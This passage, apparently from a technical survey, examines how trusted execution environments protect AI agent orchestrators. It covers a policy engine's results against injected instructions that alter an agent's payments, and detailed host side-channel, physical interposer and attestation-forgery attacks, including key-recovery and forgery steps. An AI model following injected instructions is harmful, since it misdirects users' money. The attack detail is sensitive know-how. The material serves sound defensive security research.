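| Execution flow disruption | Adding $1,000 to a transfer | 100% | 0%, with user confirmation |

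These results show that the engine enforces the rules it receives, but the researchers knew each attack when they wrote the policy against it, so the results do not show that users will write the right rules. No attacker searched the policies for gaps either. In the last scenario, Omega prompted the user to approve the transfer but did not detect that the amount had been altered.

The same engine would have blocked the same calls on an ordinary server, so the TEE did not produce these results. The TEE is meant to stop the operator from switching off the engine or changing the policy, and the benchmark did not test that. Forough and colleagues write that the MCPSecBench evaluation shows how easily an attacker can impersonate a tool server without attestation. But Bodea and colleagues left impersonation out of their tests because they believe Omega's design prevents it.

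Blocking a harmful action still leaves the user's task undone. Without a malicious instruction, GPT OSS 120B made the correct tool call for 99% of requests. With the instruction, the rate fell to 71.2%, and adding a policy raised it only to 81%. For a smaller DeepSeek model, the rate fell from 76% to 18.3%, and a policy raised it to 27.3%. An attacker could therefore stop the invoice company from paying many of its bills even if no money went to the wrong account. The researchers did not measure how often a policy blocks legitimate work when nobody is attacking.

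Each policy check took about 40 milliseconds, compared with 1.67 seconds for a typical request to the model, so the company could check every action with little delay.

### Separate machines that share memory

Researchers at Imperial College London instead kept the components in separate virtual machines and reduced the overhead of communication between them. Confidential virtual machines normally cannot share protected memory, so they have to encrypt every message they exchange.

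*CAEC* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2025) removed this restriction on Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), a TEE design for phones, servers and other devices. A small piece of firmware isolates CCA's confidential virtual machines, which Arm calls realms, so the researchers could change the isolation rules without new hardware. They say this may be impossible on SEV-SNP.

Two realms start sharing memory in four steps:

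1. One realm marks part of its own memory as a shared region.
2. The owner of each realm checks the other realm's attestation report, which includes an identifier assigned by the firmware, and passes that identifier to its own realm.
3. The first realm tells the firmware which realm may join, and whether that realm may write to the region or only read it.
4. The second realm asks to join. The firmware connects the two only if each has named the other and they agree on the size of the region.

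The identifiers stop a malicious hypervisor from substituting one realm for another. Without them, the firmware would recognize a realm only by a memory address. The hypervisor could wait until both owners had finished their checks, shut down the approved realm and start a malicious one at the same address. CAEC gives each new realm a new identifier, so the replacement could not join.

In the best case, communicating through shared memory took 209 times fewer processor cycles than sending encrypted messages. Two realms could also share one copy of a language model, which reduced the system's memory use by 17% to 44%. The design required 1,825 more lines of firmware code, an increase of about 6%. Every realm on the device depends on that firmware, including those that never share memory.

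*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) uses this shared memory to run an agent on a phone or another personal device. The agent, the language model and third-party applications run in separate realms. Each supplier checks its realm's attestation report before sending the realm any secrets, such as the model's weights or the agent's prompt. The operator here is the device's owner, who could otherwise copy the suppliers' software. *AgenTEE* assumes that the user trusts the device, so it does not protect the user's requests from the device's operating system.

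AgenTEE has no policy engine like Omega's. A banking application in its own realm could keep its access key from the agent, but the application would need its own rules for which of the agent's requests to accept.

Abdollahi and colleagues compared AgenTEE with the same software running as ordinary processes, using two simple agents (a chatbot and a travel planner) and two small models. AgenTEE took at most 5.14% longer to answer a query. With Llama 3.2 1B, for example, the chatbot took 290 seconds under AgenTEE and 278 seconds as ordinary processes.

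Those times are long because the models ran on the processor of an inexpensive development board. The board lacks CCA's protective hardware, so the researchers emulated it in software. They expect phones to be much faster. But if the model answers in two seconds instead of five minutes, any fixed delay from passing messages between realms will make up a larger share of the total time. The researchers measured only exchanges between the agent and the model, not calls to other applications.

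The same group has since worked with Microsoft on a prototype that places an agent's supervisor in a separate attested virtual machine. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that no commercial processor with CCA was available when it was written. The performance figures for all three Arm designs are therefore approximations so far.

| | Omega | CAEC | AgenTEE |
|---|---|---|---|
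| Hardware in the design | AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA H100 | Arm CCA | Arm CCA |
| How it separates components | Privilege levels within one virtual machine | Separate realms with shared memory | Separate realms, using CAEC's shared memory |
| Checks on tool calls | Policy engine | None | None |
| Main cost or saving | 7% slower per turn than ordinary virtual machines | Up to 209 times fewer processor cycles than encrypted messages | Up to 5.14% slower than ordinary processes |
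| What the prototype lacked | Privilege levels and trusted boot | CCA hardware | CCA hardware |

### What seven systems cover

Forough and colleagues compared Omega and CAEC with five other systems on nine security goals. TEESlice, CMIF and TEECHAT protect a language model and its input but do not handle tools. AttestMCP adds attestation to MCP so agents and tools can check each other. BlockA2A uses a blockchain to record what agents from different organizations do.

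| Goal | Full coverage | Partial coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping inputs secret | CMIF, TEECHAT, Omega | TEESlice |
| Keeping the model secret | TEESlice, TEECHAT, Omega | CMIF |
| Running the intended code | TEECHAT, Omega | TEESlice, CMIF |
| Keeping the agent's memory secret | CAEC | TEESlice, CMIF, TEECHAT, Omega |
| Protecting tool calls from alteration | Omega, AttestMCP | None |
| Authenticating messages | Omega, AttestMCP | CAEC, BlockA2A |
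| Tracing where results came from | AttestMCP, BlockA2A | Omega, CAEC |
| Rejecting old or replayed information | None | Omega, AttestMCP, CAEC, BlockA2A |
| Resisting side channels | None | CMIF, TEECHAT, Omega |

Omega has the broadest coverage, with a full rating on five goals and a partial rating on the other four. None of the seven systems fully covers side-channel resistance or freshness (the rejection of old or replayed information).

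Because of the freshness gap, an operator might still be able to restore an old copy of the orchestrator and make it pay invoices twice. Omega partly addresses this by numbering the entries in its agents' long-term memory with a counter, so it can detect an old copy. Forough and colleagues say that Omega still does not fully solve the freshness problem when agents pass work along a long chain.

The survey gives a system full marks for a goal when its paper describes a mechanism that directly addresses that goal. The survey team did not test the mechanisms by attacking the systems. Some of the marks are open to question. Omega gets partial credit for resisting side channels, although Bodea and colleagues state that it does not defend against them. Two of the survey's three authors also worked on CAEC, the only system with full marks for protecting an agent's memory.

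### Protected inference and protected orchestration

Commercial services have made more progress in protecting inference, which is running a model on a user's input, than in protecting orchestration. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, for example, shields a request and its answer from the people who run the servers. If an orchestrator on an ordinary server used such an answer to approve a payment, the server's operator could still change the decision or steal the bank key.

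Confidential inference now adds fairly little overhead on current GPUs. Forough and colleagues cite tests with Intel TDX and the H100 in which confidential mode reduced throughput by 4% to 8%, and by less when the GPU handled more requests at once. TEECHAT, which runs on Azure's confidential virtual machines, had negligible overhead with models of more than 30 billion parameters, because computation takes up most of the time for models that large.

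NVIDIA, which sells hardware for protected inference, has separately developed OpenShell, a program for supervising agents. *Airlock*, by Abdollahi and colleagues, describes how OpenShell's supervisor checks an agent's network connections against a policy and adds the real credentials only when it sends an approved request. This protects the credentials from the agent. But OpenShell normally isolates the agent from the supervisor with software such as containers, so whoever controls the server can still read the credentials.

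The invoice company could rent a confidential virtual machine today and run its orchestrator inside it. That would protect the bank key from the cloud provider, but the company would have to build or adapt its own policy checks and arrange attestation for the model and every agent. Forough and colleagues conclude that no widely established framework yet combines these parts for agents in production.

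They also cite a 2025 International Data Corporation survey in which 75% of more than 600 IT leaders said their organizations were adopting confidential computing, with 18% using it in production and 57% still testing it. These figures cover confidential computing for any purpose, so the share of organizations that protect an orchestrator this way is probably much smaller.

### Attacks missing from the tests

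Experiments with Omega, CAEC and AgenTEE show that such systems can run real agents or exchange data with tolerable overhead, but none of them measured how well the system withstands a hostile operator. Omega's attack tests used malicious text, while the security claims for CAEC and AgenTEE rest on an analysis of their designs. All three exclude physical attacks and side channels and assume that the hardware works as its maker intended.

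A system can do well in speed tests and still have a serious security flaw. Forough and colleagues describe a popular shortcut in systems that split a model between a TEE and an ordinary GPU. The TEE disguises the data it sends to the GPU with secret values, which it prepares in advance and reuses to save time. In 2026, researchers exploited this reuse to recover the weights of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model in about six minutes. They also extended the attack to 405-billion-parameter models.

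## Side-channel and other software attacks by the host

A confidential virtual machine encrypts its memory, but the operator's hypervisor still decides when the machine gets processor time, supplies its memory pages and carries its disk and network traffic. The hypervisor and the virtual machine also share the processor's caches. A dishonest operator can exploit all of this through software, without physical access to the server.

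Some of these attacks only read secrets. In a side-channel attack, for example, the operator infers protected data from signals such as timing or memory traffic, without decrypting anything. The orchestrator still runs as written, so its attestation report remains true even though the operator has learned what was in the invoice. Other attacks alter execution and can make the measured code skip its payment check, in which case the claim that it ran as written is false. An attack that only reads can still seriously undermine attestation if it exposes the orchestrator's private key, because the operator can then impersonate the orchestrator.

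### Page accesses

Hypervisors manage memory in pages, usually 4 kilobytes each. A hypervisor can make a page temporarily unavailable, and when the virtual machine next uses that page, the processor notifies the hypervisor. By repeating this, the operator gets an ordered list of the pages a program used, though not their contents. If the program uses one page for approved invoices and another for rejected ones, the list shows whether it approved an invoice.

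Intel tried to prevent this in TDX by putting the page tables under the control of the TDX module, a trusted program that Intel signs. But *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) showed that the hypervisor can get the same list by having the module block and unblock pages. The module offers this function so that a provider can, for example, move a virtual machine to another server. TDX has no setting to turn it off, even for machines that will never move. AMD explicitly says that SEV-SNP does not protect against this kind of monitoring.

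Jo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SparSEEty*, used page accesses to recover prompts and answers from a language model in a TDX virtual machine. The model ran on PowerInfer, a program that speeds up models by skipping the weights of the many neurons that output zero for a given token (a word or part of a word). The weights it reads therefore depend on the text. The researchers monitored 100 neurons, less than 0.03% of the total, and compared the pattern with the one their own copy of the model produced for each likely next word.

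The recovered text scored above 0.95 on BLEU, which measures the overlap between two texts and gives a perfect match a score of 1. Monitoring slowed the model by 3.7% to 7.2%, which a customer could mistake for a busy server. The attacker needs a copy of the base model, but the attack still worked on a model with private adapter weights when the researchers monitored 400 neurons. A customer can avoid the attack by turning off the shortcut, but the model will then run more slowly. Jo and colleagues cite a 32% reduction in computation from such shortcuts for the OPT-6.7B model.

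### Cache timing

A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data, which these processors store in blocks of 64 bytes. The hypervisor shares caches with the virtual machine, so it can time its own memory accesses to find out which blocks the virtual machine has used. This is 64 times more precise than tracking page accesses.

Hornetz and colleagues combined the two methods to attack tokenizers. A tokenizer converts a prompt into numbers by looking up each piece of text in a table, which for Meta's Llama 3.2 has 128,256 entries. The entries stay in the same place in memory while the program runs, so the sequence of lookups reveals the prompt.

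The researchers tried to recover 500 one-sentence questions, observing each only once. They scored each result by counting the single-character edits needed to correct it, dividing by the length of the longer text and subtracting the answer from 1. The average score was 91.5% for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Google's Gemma 3, and they recovered more than half the questions perfectly with each model. In another test, they gave the models invented personal records and recovered complete credit card details from 79.2% of the records with Llama and 93.6% with Gemma.

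The attacker first has to find the table in memory. For Llama, that took about six hours and roughly 4,000 of the attacker's own prompts, although the researchers describe faster methods. The accuracy figures assume this step has succeeded. They also come from a small virtual machine with one processor core, and a busy server might produce noisier traces.

Hornetz and colleagues report that all three Xeon processors they tested were vulnerable. A confidential GPU would not prevent their attack, because tokenization normally runs on the central processor. A confidential GPU should prevent Jo and colleagues' attack, which relies on the model's weights being in the virtual machine's own memory. Both teams ran their models on central processors, so their results do not measure what a confidential GPU might leak.

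### Transient execution

Modern processors save time by working ahead. For example, a processor may continue before a permission check finishes and discard the results if the check fails. The discarded work leaves traces in the cache, which an attacker can detect by timing memory accesses. These transient-execution attacks can reveal the protected data itself, whereas page and cache monitoring reveal only how a program used it.

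Foreshadow, published in 2018, exploited Intel processors that briefly kept using cached data they should have blocked. The researchers read the memory of SGX enclaves, including the attestation key in Intel's own signing enclave. Intel updated the processors' internal instructions (microcode) to clear the affected cache when the processor leaves an enclave.

Load Value Injection (2020) feeds the attacker's data into enclave computations that the processor later discards, but which leave traces of the enclave's secrets. The attack exposes these secrets without changing the program's final results. Software developers had to add barriers to the enclave's code to prevent it, and the researchers found that full protection made enclaves 2 to 19 times slower.

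Downfall (2023) exploited an instruction that gathers scattered items from memory. It could leak data that other programs, including SGX enclaves, had left in a buffer inside the processor. It affected Intel server processors up to the third-generation Xeon Scalable, the type in Azure's DCsv3 machines, but not the newer Xeons that support TDX. Intel released a microcode fix but warned that it could slow some programs by up to 50%.

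### Single-stepping

A hypervisor can also interrupt a virtual machine after every instruction, which makes page and cache observations much more precise. Intel's TDX includes a defense that checks for suspiciously frequent interruptions and then lets the virtual machine run a random number of instructions before the next interruption. The defense originally relied on elapsed time, so TDXdown, an attack published in 2024, evaded it by slowing the processor down.

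Intel switched to counting instructions, and version 1.5.06 of the TDX module stopped all known single-stepping attacks. In 2025, *TDXploit* revived them by predicting the random numbers the defense relied on. The attack single-stepped with more than 99.99% accuracy, better than an attacker could do without the defense.

Hornetz and colleagues note that each step takes about 3.7 milliseconds, so a program with a time limit would easily detect the attack. At that rate, a billion instructions would take about six weeks. They also report that Intel plans to fix the flaw. TDXdown and TDXploit interfere with the program's timing but do not change its results.

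### Attacks that alter execution

CacheWarp (2023) made an SEV-SNP virtual machine use outdated data. A program's latest changes often stay in the cache before they reach main memory. The hypervisor could discard these changes so that the program continued with the old values. Researchers used this to log in without a password and to gain administrator rights. AMD released a microcode fix for its third-generation EPYC processors.

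Heckler (2024) used interrupts, the signals that make a processor pause its current work and run a handler. The hypervisor has to deliver some interrupts to the virtual machine, but Heckler sent one whose handler changes a value the program is using. The researchers used this to get past password checks on both SEV-SNP and TDX. Linux developers fixed the flaw in the guest's kernel, so a verifier has to require the measurement of a fixed kernel. A new platform version alone would not prove that the virtual machine is safe.

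*StackWarp* (2026) describes an attack on the stack pointer, which a program uses to find its temporary data and the place to resume after a subroutine. The hypervisor could change a hidden processor setting to shift this pointer inside an SEV-SNP virtual machine running on the same core. According to SC Media, attackers could use the flaw to recover private keys, bypass password checks and gain greater privileges.

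*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack on SEV-SNP carried out while the server was starting. A security processor in AMD's chips fills in a table of who owns each memory page, and the hardware checks this table before allowing access. The researchers altered the server's boot firmware, which AMD's design treats as untrusted, so that the security processor's entries never reached the table. The hypervisor could then read and change the customer's memory, run the virtual machine in a debugging mode and forge attestation reports.

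The team's second attack also enabled debugging and report forgery. In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) exploited the hypervisor's ability to request routine jobs from the security processor, such as moving a page. They arranged the memory addresses so that the security processor changed settings on the chip's internal devices that the hypervisor had no permission to change itself. This turned off one of SEV-SNP's protections. The attack took 1 to 25 milliseconds and always succeeded.

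With a forged report, the operator could pass off an altered orchestrator as the approved one and obtain the invoice company's bank key.

The table shows the status of the most recent attacks on TDX and SEV-SNP.

| Attack | Vulnerable platforms | Reads secrets or alters execution | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDXploit (2025) | Intel TDX | Reads | Intel has announced plans for a fix |
| TDXRay (2026) | Intel TDX | Reads | No patch; Intel advises changing the software |
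| SparSEEty (2026) | Intel TDX, when a model on the central processor skips inactive neurons | Reads | Turning off the shortcut |
| StackWarp (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP on EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 | Alters | Microcode or firmware update |
| Fabricked (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP on the same four series | Both | Firmware update |
| BREAKFAST (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors | Both | AMD has issued CVE-2025-61971 and CVE-2025-61972 |

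Researchers are still finding new flaws. In February, AMD (2026) disclosed a firmware bug that could let a malicious hypervisor bypass the page-ownership table. In June, *Telescope* (2026) described a side channel in TDX involving performance counters, which record events inside the processor.

### What an orchestrator could reveal

The invoice orchestrator passes every invoice through a tokenizer, so supplier names, amounts and account numbers are at risk. The operator needs to submit its own text to locate the tokenizer's table. It could do that by emailing invoices to the company, although thousands of strange invoices would probably attract attention. The attack by Jo and colleagues requires no submissions.

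The system prompt is also at risk. If it states the payment limit, an operator working with a fraudster could learn that limit and help the fraudster keep invoices just below it. The wording of the prompt would also help the fraudster write hidden instructions that the model is likely to follow.

The model's answers are also exposed, and Jo and colleagues recovered them directly. On ordinary computers, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025) used cache side channels to recover both the input and the output of language models. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) describes an attack on the step that turns a model's numerical output back into text. The attack worked on OpenClaw, a popular agent system. In a TEE, the operator would lack some of the access these attacks use, but the software would still perform the same lookups.

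The bank key is safer if the company keeps it out of the model's prompt, where the tokenizer could reveal it as it did the credit card numbers. Modern encryption software avoids memory accesses that depend on its keys, so an operator would learn little by watching it. Older software may not be safe. Hornetz and colleagues tested an outdated implementation of AES, a standard encryption method, that looks up values in tables. Their two most reliable methods recovered part of the first byte of the key in every trial, in less than a fifth of a second.

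The operator can often tell which tool the orchestrator chose from the network address it contacts. If the tool runs inside the same virtual machine, page accesses might reveal which code ran. The TDX experiments measured only the recovery of prompts and answers, so it is an open question how reliably an operator could identify tool calls this way.

Message sizes can also reveal decisions, because encryption usually hides the content of a message but not its length. If the account agent replies "match" or "no match", the longer encrypted message means a rejection. The company can prevent this by padding every reply to the same length. Conversations with an outside model are harder to disguise. CyberInsider's *Microsoft warns of Whisper Leak side channel on encrypted LLM traffic* reports that Microsoft researchers trained classifiers to recognize sensitive topics from the sizes and timing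 of encrypted packets. They collected more than 21,000 queries for each of 28 models.

### Patches and version numbers

Chip makers fix many of these flaws with new microcode or firmware, and verifiers can then reject reports from older platform versions. AMD publishes the minimum versions to require. For example, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) tells customers with EPYC 9005 servers to require version 5 or later of the SNP firmware, which excludes servers vulnerable to Fabricked.

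This check should work even though Fabricked can forge a measurement. AMD derives the key that signs each report partly from the firmware version, so a platform running old firmware cannot produce a newer version's signature. Intel's reports also contain security version numbers, and Intel publishes lists of which versions are out of date.

Version checks offer no protection before a fix exists. Schlüter and colleagues reported Fabricked to AMD in August 2025. AMD released the main server fixes between November 26 and December 15 and published its bulletin in April 2026. Until the fixes came out, every vulnerable server could pass attestation, and customers had no safe version to require. Anyone who had discovered the flaw independently could have exploited it without the customer knowing.

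Customers may also not know which version to require after a fix comes out. AMD released a microcode fix for StackWarp in July 2025 but did not disclose the flaw until January 15, 2026. According to the revision history of AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*, the company added the minimum version numbers for attestation on February 27, six weeks after disclosure.

AMD sends firmware to server manufacturers, which prepare their own updates for cloud providers to install. If the invoice company immediately requires the new version, its orchestrator may not be able to get the bank key until the provider updates its servers. If the company waits, a dishonest provider can keep using the vulnerable version. The people who set verification policies have sometimes chosen to wait. After ÆPIC Leak, an SGX flaw, was disclosed in 2022, vulnerable machines continued to pass attestation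 for months.

An update also cannot recover secrets that an operator has already copied. A new report shows that the platform is up to date, but not whether someone attacked it last month. The company should therefore replace the bank key after moving to a repaired platform.

Severity scores can make such flaws look less urgent than they are. AMD rated StackWarp 3.2 out of 10, or "low", under one version of the standard scoring system. That system lowers the score when an attacker needs administrator access, but a malicious cloud operator already has it. AMD also rated the effect on integrity as low, while *StackWarp* describes the attack as "fully breaking integrity". AMD rated Fabricked as causing no loss of confidentiality, although Schlüter and colleagues could read the victim's memory.

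Security reviews find some flaws before anyone publishes an attack. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi et al., 2026) describes a review that Google and Intel did together in 2025. Google notes that earlier reviews of TDX, by Google and Intel and by Microsoft and Intel, had each found several vulnerabilities. Such reviews help, but a customer cannot tell how many flaws remain.

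Vendors will not release updates for many side channels. Hornetz and colleagues reported their attack to Intel and several AI and cloud companies in November 2025. Intel writes in a brief security notice, *TDXRay* (2026), that developers can prevent the attack by following its guidance on side channels. AMD's *TDXRay* (2026) classes the techniques as known behavior outside SEV-SNP's threat model and also recommends careful programming. Omega's designers also exclude side channels from their threat model. An orchestrator can therefore run on a fully updated platform, pass every check and still leak its prompts.

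### Constant-time code and its limits

Constant-time code performs the same sequence of operations and memory accesses regardless of its secret data, so a host that times it or watches its memory accesses learns nothing about that data. Cryptographers have written code this way for years, and it works well for small, fixed calculations such as encrypting a block of data.

Hornetz and colleagues applied the same principle to a tokenizer by replacing its table with an oblivious map, a data structure that produces indistinguishable access patterns for different lookups. Each lookup took 53 to 369 times as long, but still only microseconds. For short prompts, the delay would be small compared with the time the model takes to answer. They recommend further work on long prompts. *OTRO* (2026) also explores using oblivious memory to protect tokenizers.

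Protecting the tokenizer does not protect the rest of the system. A basic neural network layer reads all its weights for every token, so its memory accesses reveal little about the text. But systems such as PowerInfer run large models faster by skipping work that a particular input does not need, and each shortcut may create a new leak. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few parts of the network, raise a similar concern. To hide the choice completely, the system would have to read every part or disguise its accesses, and either would use up much of the time saved. Forough and colleagues list leakage during text generation as an open problem.

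The customer could also try to detect an attack from inside the virtual machine. Hornetz and colleagues suggest watching for unusual numbers of page faults and cache misses. However, one of their four methods causes no page faults, and the small slowdown from Jo and colleagues' attack could be hard to distinguish from normal variation. Hardware changes would be more reliable. Intel could let customers lock the page tables of virtual machines that never move between hosts, or change the caches so that a hypervisor's accesses no longer conflict with the virtual machine's.

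The orchestrator's ordinary code would still be hard to protect. It parses invoices, searches the supplier register and follows different paths for approved and rejected payments. Making it all constant-time would mean rewriting most of the program and its libraries. The company can more easily protect a few important parts by using constant-time encryption, keeping credentials out of prompts and padding messages.

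## Physical attacks and forged attestation

Chip makers can fix many software attacks with new firmware, but they cannot change how an existing processor encrypts its memory. An operator with the server in its own building can exploit this by fitting an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and its socket, to observe the encrypted data passing through. In 2025, researchers showed that an attacker could use this data to steal attestation keys and then sign valid reports for software that never ran in a TEE.

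### Deterministic memory encryption

Intel's server processors encrypt memory with a method called AES-XTS. The encrypted form of each 16-byte block depends on three things:

`ciphertext = E(key, address, contents)`

Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025) explains that if a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the ciphertext is the same both times. This is deterministic encryption, which AMD's SEV-SNP also uses.

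Someone watching the memory bus, the wires between the processor and its memory, can therefore recognize repeated values without decrypting them. Suppose the invoice orchestrator records each decision at a fixed address, as 1 for "approve" or 0 for "reject", and the rest of the block never changes. Only two different ciphertexts will ever appear at that address. The watcher can email an invoice that the company is certain to reject, see which ciphertext means "reject", and then read every later decision.

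Including a value that changes with each message in the encryption would hide the repetition. NVIDIA's confidential GPUs do this for data traveling between the GPU and the central processor, using a number that increases with every message, so identical messages produce different ciphertexts (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). A tag on each message lets the receiver detect any alteration. Each end keeps its own count, so it can also reject an old message that someone resends.

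This is harder to do for memory because the processor may need any block at any time. It would have to store a counter and a tag for every block, protect those too, and fetch them with the data. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, reports that the earlier version of SGX on PCs did not have this weakness, and that Intel adopted deterministic encryption to increase protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. The change also removed the protection against altered or replayed memory.

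### From repeated ciphertexts to a signing key

A watcher can use the same method to recover a cryptographic key. To sign a message with ECDSA, a common signature scheme, a program chooses a secret, single-use number *k* and multiplies a point on a curve by it. To save time, the program first builds a table of the point's multiples, then works through *k* a few bits at a time, looking up the entry for each group of bits.

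Chuang and colleagues built a dictionary of the ciphertexts of the table's entries. They then watched the bus as the program picked out each entry and looked up its ciphertext in the dictionary. Each match gave them a few more bits of *k*. Anyone who knows *k* can calculate the private key *d* from the finished signature:

`d = (s·k − h) / r  (mod n)`

Here *r* and *s* are the two halves of the signature, *h* is the hash of the message and *n* is a public constant. The researchers needed to watch only one signature to obtain an Intel attestation key.

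Constant-time code hides which addresses a program uses, but it does not prevent this attack, because the program still has to store the entry it picked and the ciphertext depends on that entry. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from the constant-time ECDSA code in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, while it ran in an SEV-SNP virtual machine on one of AMD's recent Zen 5 processors. These processors stop the hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's encrypted memory. This blocks earlier software versions of the attack, but it does not stop a device attached to the memory bus from reading the ciphertext.

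### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

Physical attacks on memory predate 2025. In 2020, *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, by Lee, Jung and colleagues, showed that someone watching the bus could learn an enclave's pattern of memory accesses from the addresses, which the processor does not encrypt. Chuang and colleagues note that earlier work put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000; the three attacks of 2025 cost far less. Companies that relied on TEEs had often dismissed physical attacks as possible only in a laboratory.

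Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses a physical device to tamper with memory. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that the device behaves normally during startup and passes all trust checks. Once the attacker switches it on, it redirects protected addresses to locations they control, letting them corrupt encrypted memory or restore an old copy. Intel confirms that this let the researchers read and write SGX-protected memory at will. KU Leuven says the device costs less than 50 euros.

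SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* describes how WireTap, a passive attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, recovered the key that signs SGX attestation reports. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 post by an engineer at Ritual, which is building a blockchain that uses TEEs, says this took less than 45 minutes. The researchers then used a forged report to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain that runs private programs in SGX enclaves, and received the secret seed its members share.

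Both attacks worked on servers with older DDR4 memory. Much of the same team then carried out TEE.fail on DDR5, which newer servers use. The attack takes about 15 minutes according to the Ritual engineer's post, but three minutes according to a press account quoted in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025).

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEEs attacked | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
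| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Access needed | Physical | Physical | Physical, plus control of the operating system's kernel |
| Cost of equipment | About $50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Result | Reading, corrupting or replaying protected memory | SGX attestation key | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from an SEV-SNP virtual machine |

TEE.fail also requires control of the host's kernel, but a cloud operator, the adversary that TEEs are mainly meant to stop, already has it. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6 as the affected platforms.

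### What a forged report can do

On Intel servers, all SGX and TDX attestation depends on one small enclave that Intel signs. The enclave holds a key that Intel has certified for the server's processor, and uses it to certify the attestation key that signs reports. Chuang and colleagues extracted the certifying key from a machine with the status "UpToDate", meaning that Intel considered its firmware current. They could then create their own attestation key, certify it with the extracted key and sign any report. According to the Ritual engineer's post, one of their forged TDX reports passed verification as UpToDate even though it contained nonsensical measurements.

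If a thief steals the invoice company's bank key, the company can cancel it and issue a new one. A thief with an attestation key can get the new one too:

1. The operator copies the orchestrator to an ordinary server, removes the payment checks and generates a pair of keys.
2. The company's verifier sends a nonce.
3. The operator writes a report containing the approved orchestrator's measurement, the current firmware version, the nonce and a hash of the operator's own public key. It signs the report with the attestation key it has certified.
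4. The verifier follows the certificates back to Intel and compares every field with the value it expects. They all match.
5. The company encrypts the bank key with the operator's public key and sends it.

The company might notice the fraudulent payments and replace the bank key, but its key server would send the replacement to the same impostor. The operator could also forge an attestation report for a sub-agent. A genuine orchestrator in a genuine TEE would then accept a fake account agent that reports a match for every supplier.

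A stolen key also works far from the processor it came from. A fraudster could buy a Xeon server, extract its key at home and later gain administrator access to the cloud provider's systems. The fraudster could then redirect the company's connection to a forged orchestrator without entering the data center. The verifier would detect the forgery only if it checked which processor the report's certificate belonged to.

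GPU attestation can fail in a similar way. Chuang and colleagues tested two applications built with dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running software under TDX. One hosted programming notebooks and the other was a chat interface for a language model. The researchers presented a GPU report from a different computer as their own, and both applications passed NVIDIA's attestation while the work ran without TEE protection.

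Omega includes a hash of the GPU's report in the platform's report. This would not stop an operator who can forge the platform's report, because they could insert the hash of any GPU report and then read the company's invoices on an unprotected GPU.

An attacker may be able to steal secrets without forging an attestation. Chuang and colleagues also took a Secret Network server's own private key directly from its enclave and used it to obtain a master key that all the network's validators share. Better protection for Intel's attestation enclaves would not have prevented this theft. The invoice company could limit such losses by giving each orchestrator its own bank key with a low spending limit, so that one compromised server does not expose every orchestrator's key.

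### What the vendors promise

AMD responded to TEE.fail in a short bulletin, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), stating that it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel takes the same position on WireTap and Battering RAM and does not plan to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability. It points out that it described the limits of its memory encryption in 2021, when it brought SGX to multiprocessor servers. Intel later said that TEE.fail did not change its position.

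NVIDIA promises more protection against physical attacks than Intel and AMD do. In NVIDIA's paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur put "basic physical attacks" in scope and "sophisticated" ones out of scope. They also state a goal of ensuring that interposers on the PCIe connection and on DDR memory cannot leak data or code. TEE.fail, which became public two months after the paper's date, uses an interposer on DDR memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur leave the protection of that memory to Intel and AMD, which exclude such attacks. The TEE.fail researchers did not break the encryption between the GPU and the processor, but a customer who relied on NVIDIA's stated goal would have expected more protection than the complete system provides.

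Chuang and colleagues object that these exclusions do not fit the way people use TEEs. The chip makers expect the operator of a data center to keep attackers away from the hardware, but many customers use TEEs because they do not want to trust the operator. The security researcher HD Moore made the same point in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, a press report from October 2025, saying he was surprised that Intel and AMD would exclude physical access "when it's the entire point".

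The vendors disclosed the exclusion, but it is hard to defend when the technology is marketed as protection from the cloud provider itself. BuilderNet, for example, which assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions and handles millions of dollars in value each month, uses TDX so that participants need not trust its server operators. Chuang and colleagues showed that a malicious operator could steal its configuration secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection. According to the Ritual engineer's post, they tested this on an instance that was not in production use.

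### Revoking keys and checking the machine

A chip maker can revoke the certificate of a processor whose key has leaked, and verifiers will then reject its reports. But someone has to discover the theft first, which is hard because a device that only watches the bus does not change the program's results, and a forged report looks like a real one. Revoking every affected processor would shut down most of the servers that customers use for confidential computing. New firmware that changed the keys would force a thief to repeat the attack but would not prevent it. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with a microcode update.

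The verifier can instead accept only processors on a list, as RFC 9334 suggests. The certificates behind a report identify the processor, so a key from the fraudster's own server would fail this check. Intel similarly says that platform owners can show which platforms they control by identifying the certificates they hold, and that customers should understand how those platforms are physically protected. The list has to stay up to date because the provider may move the orchestrator to another server at any time. The list would not help if someone had extracted the key from a server on it.

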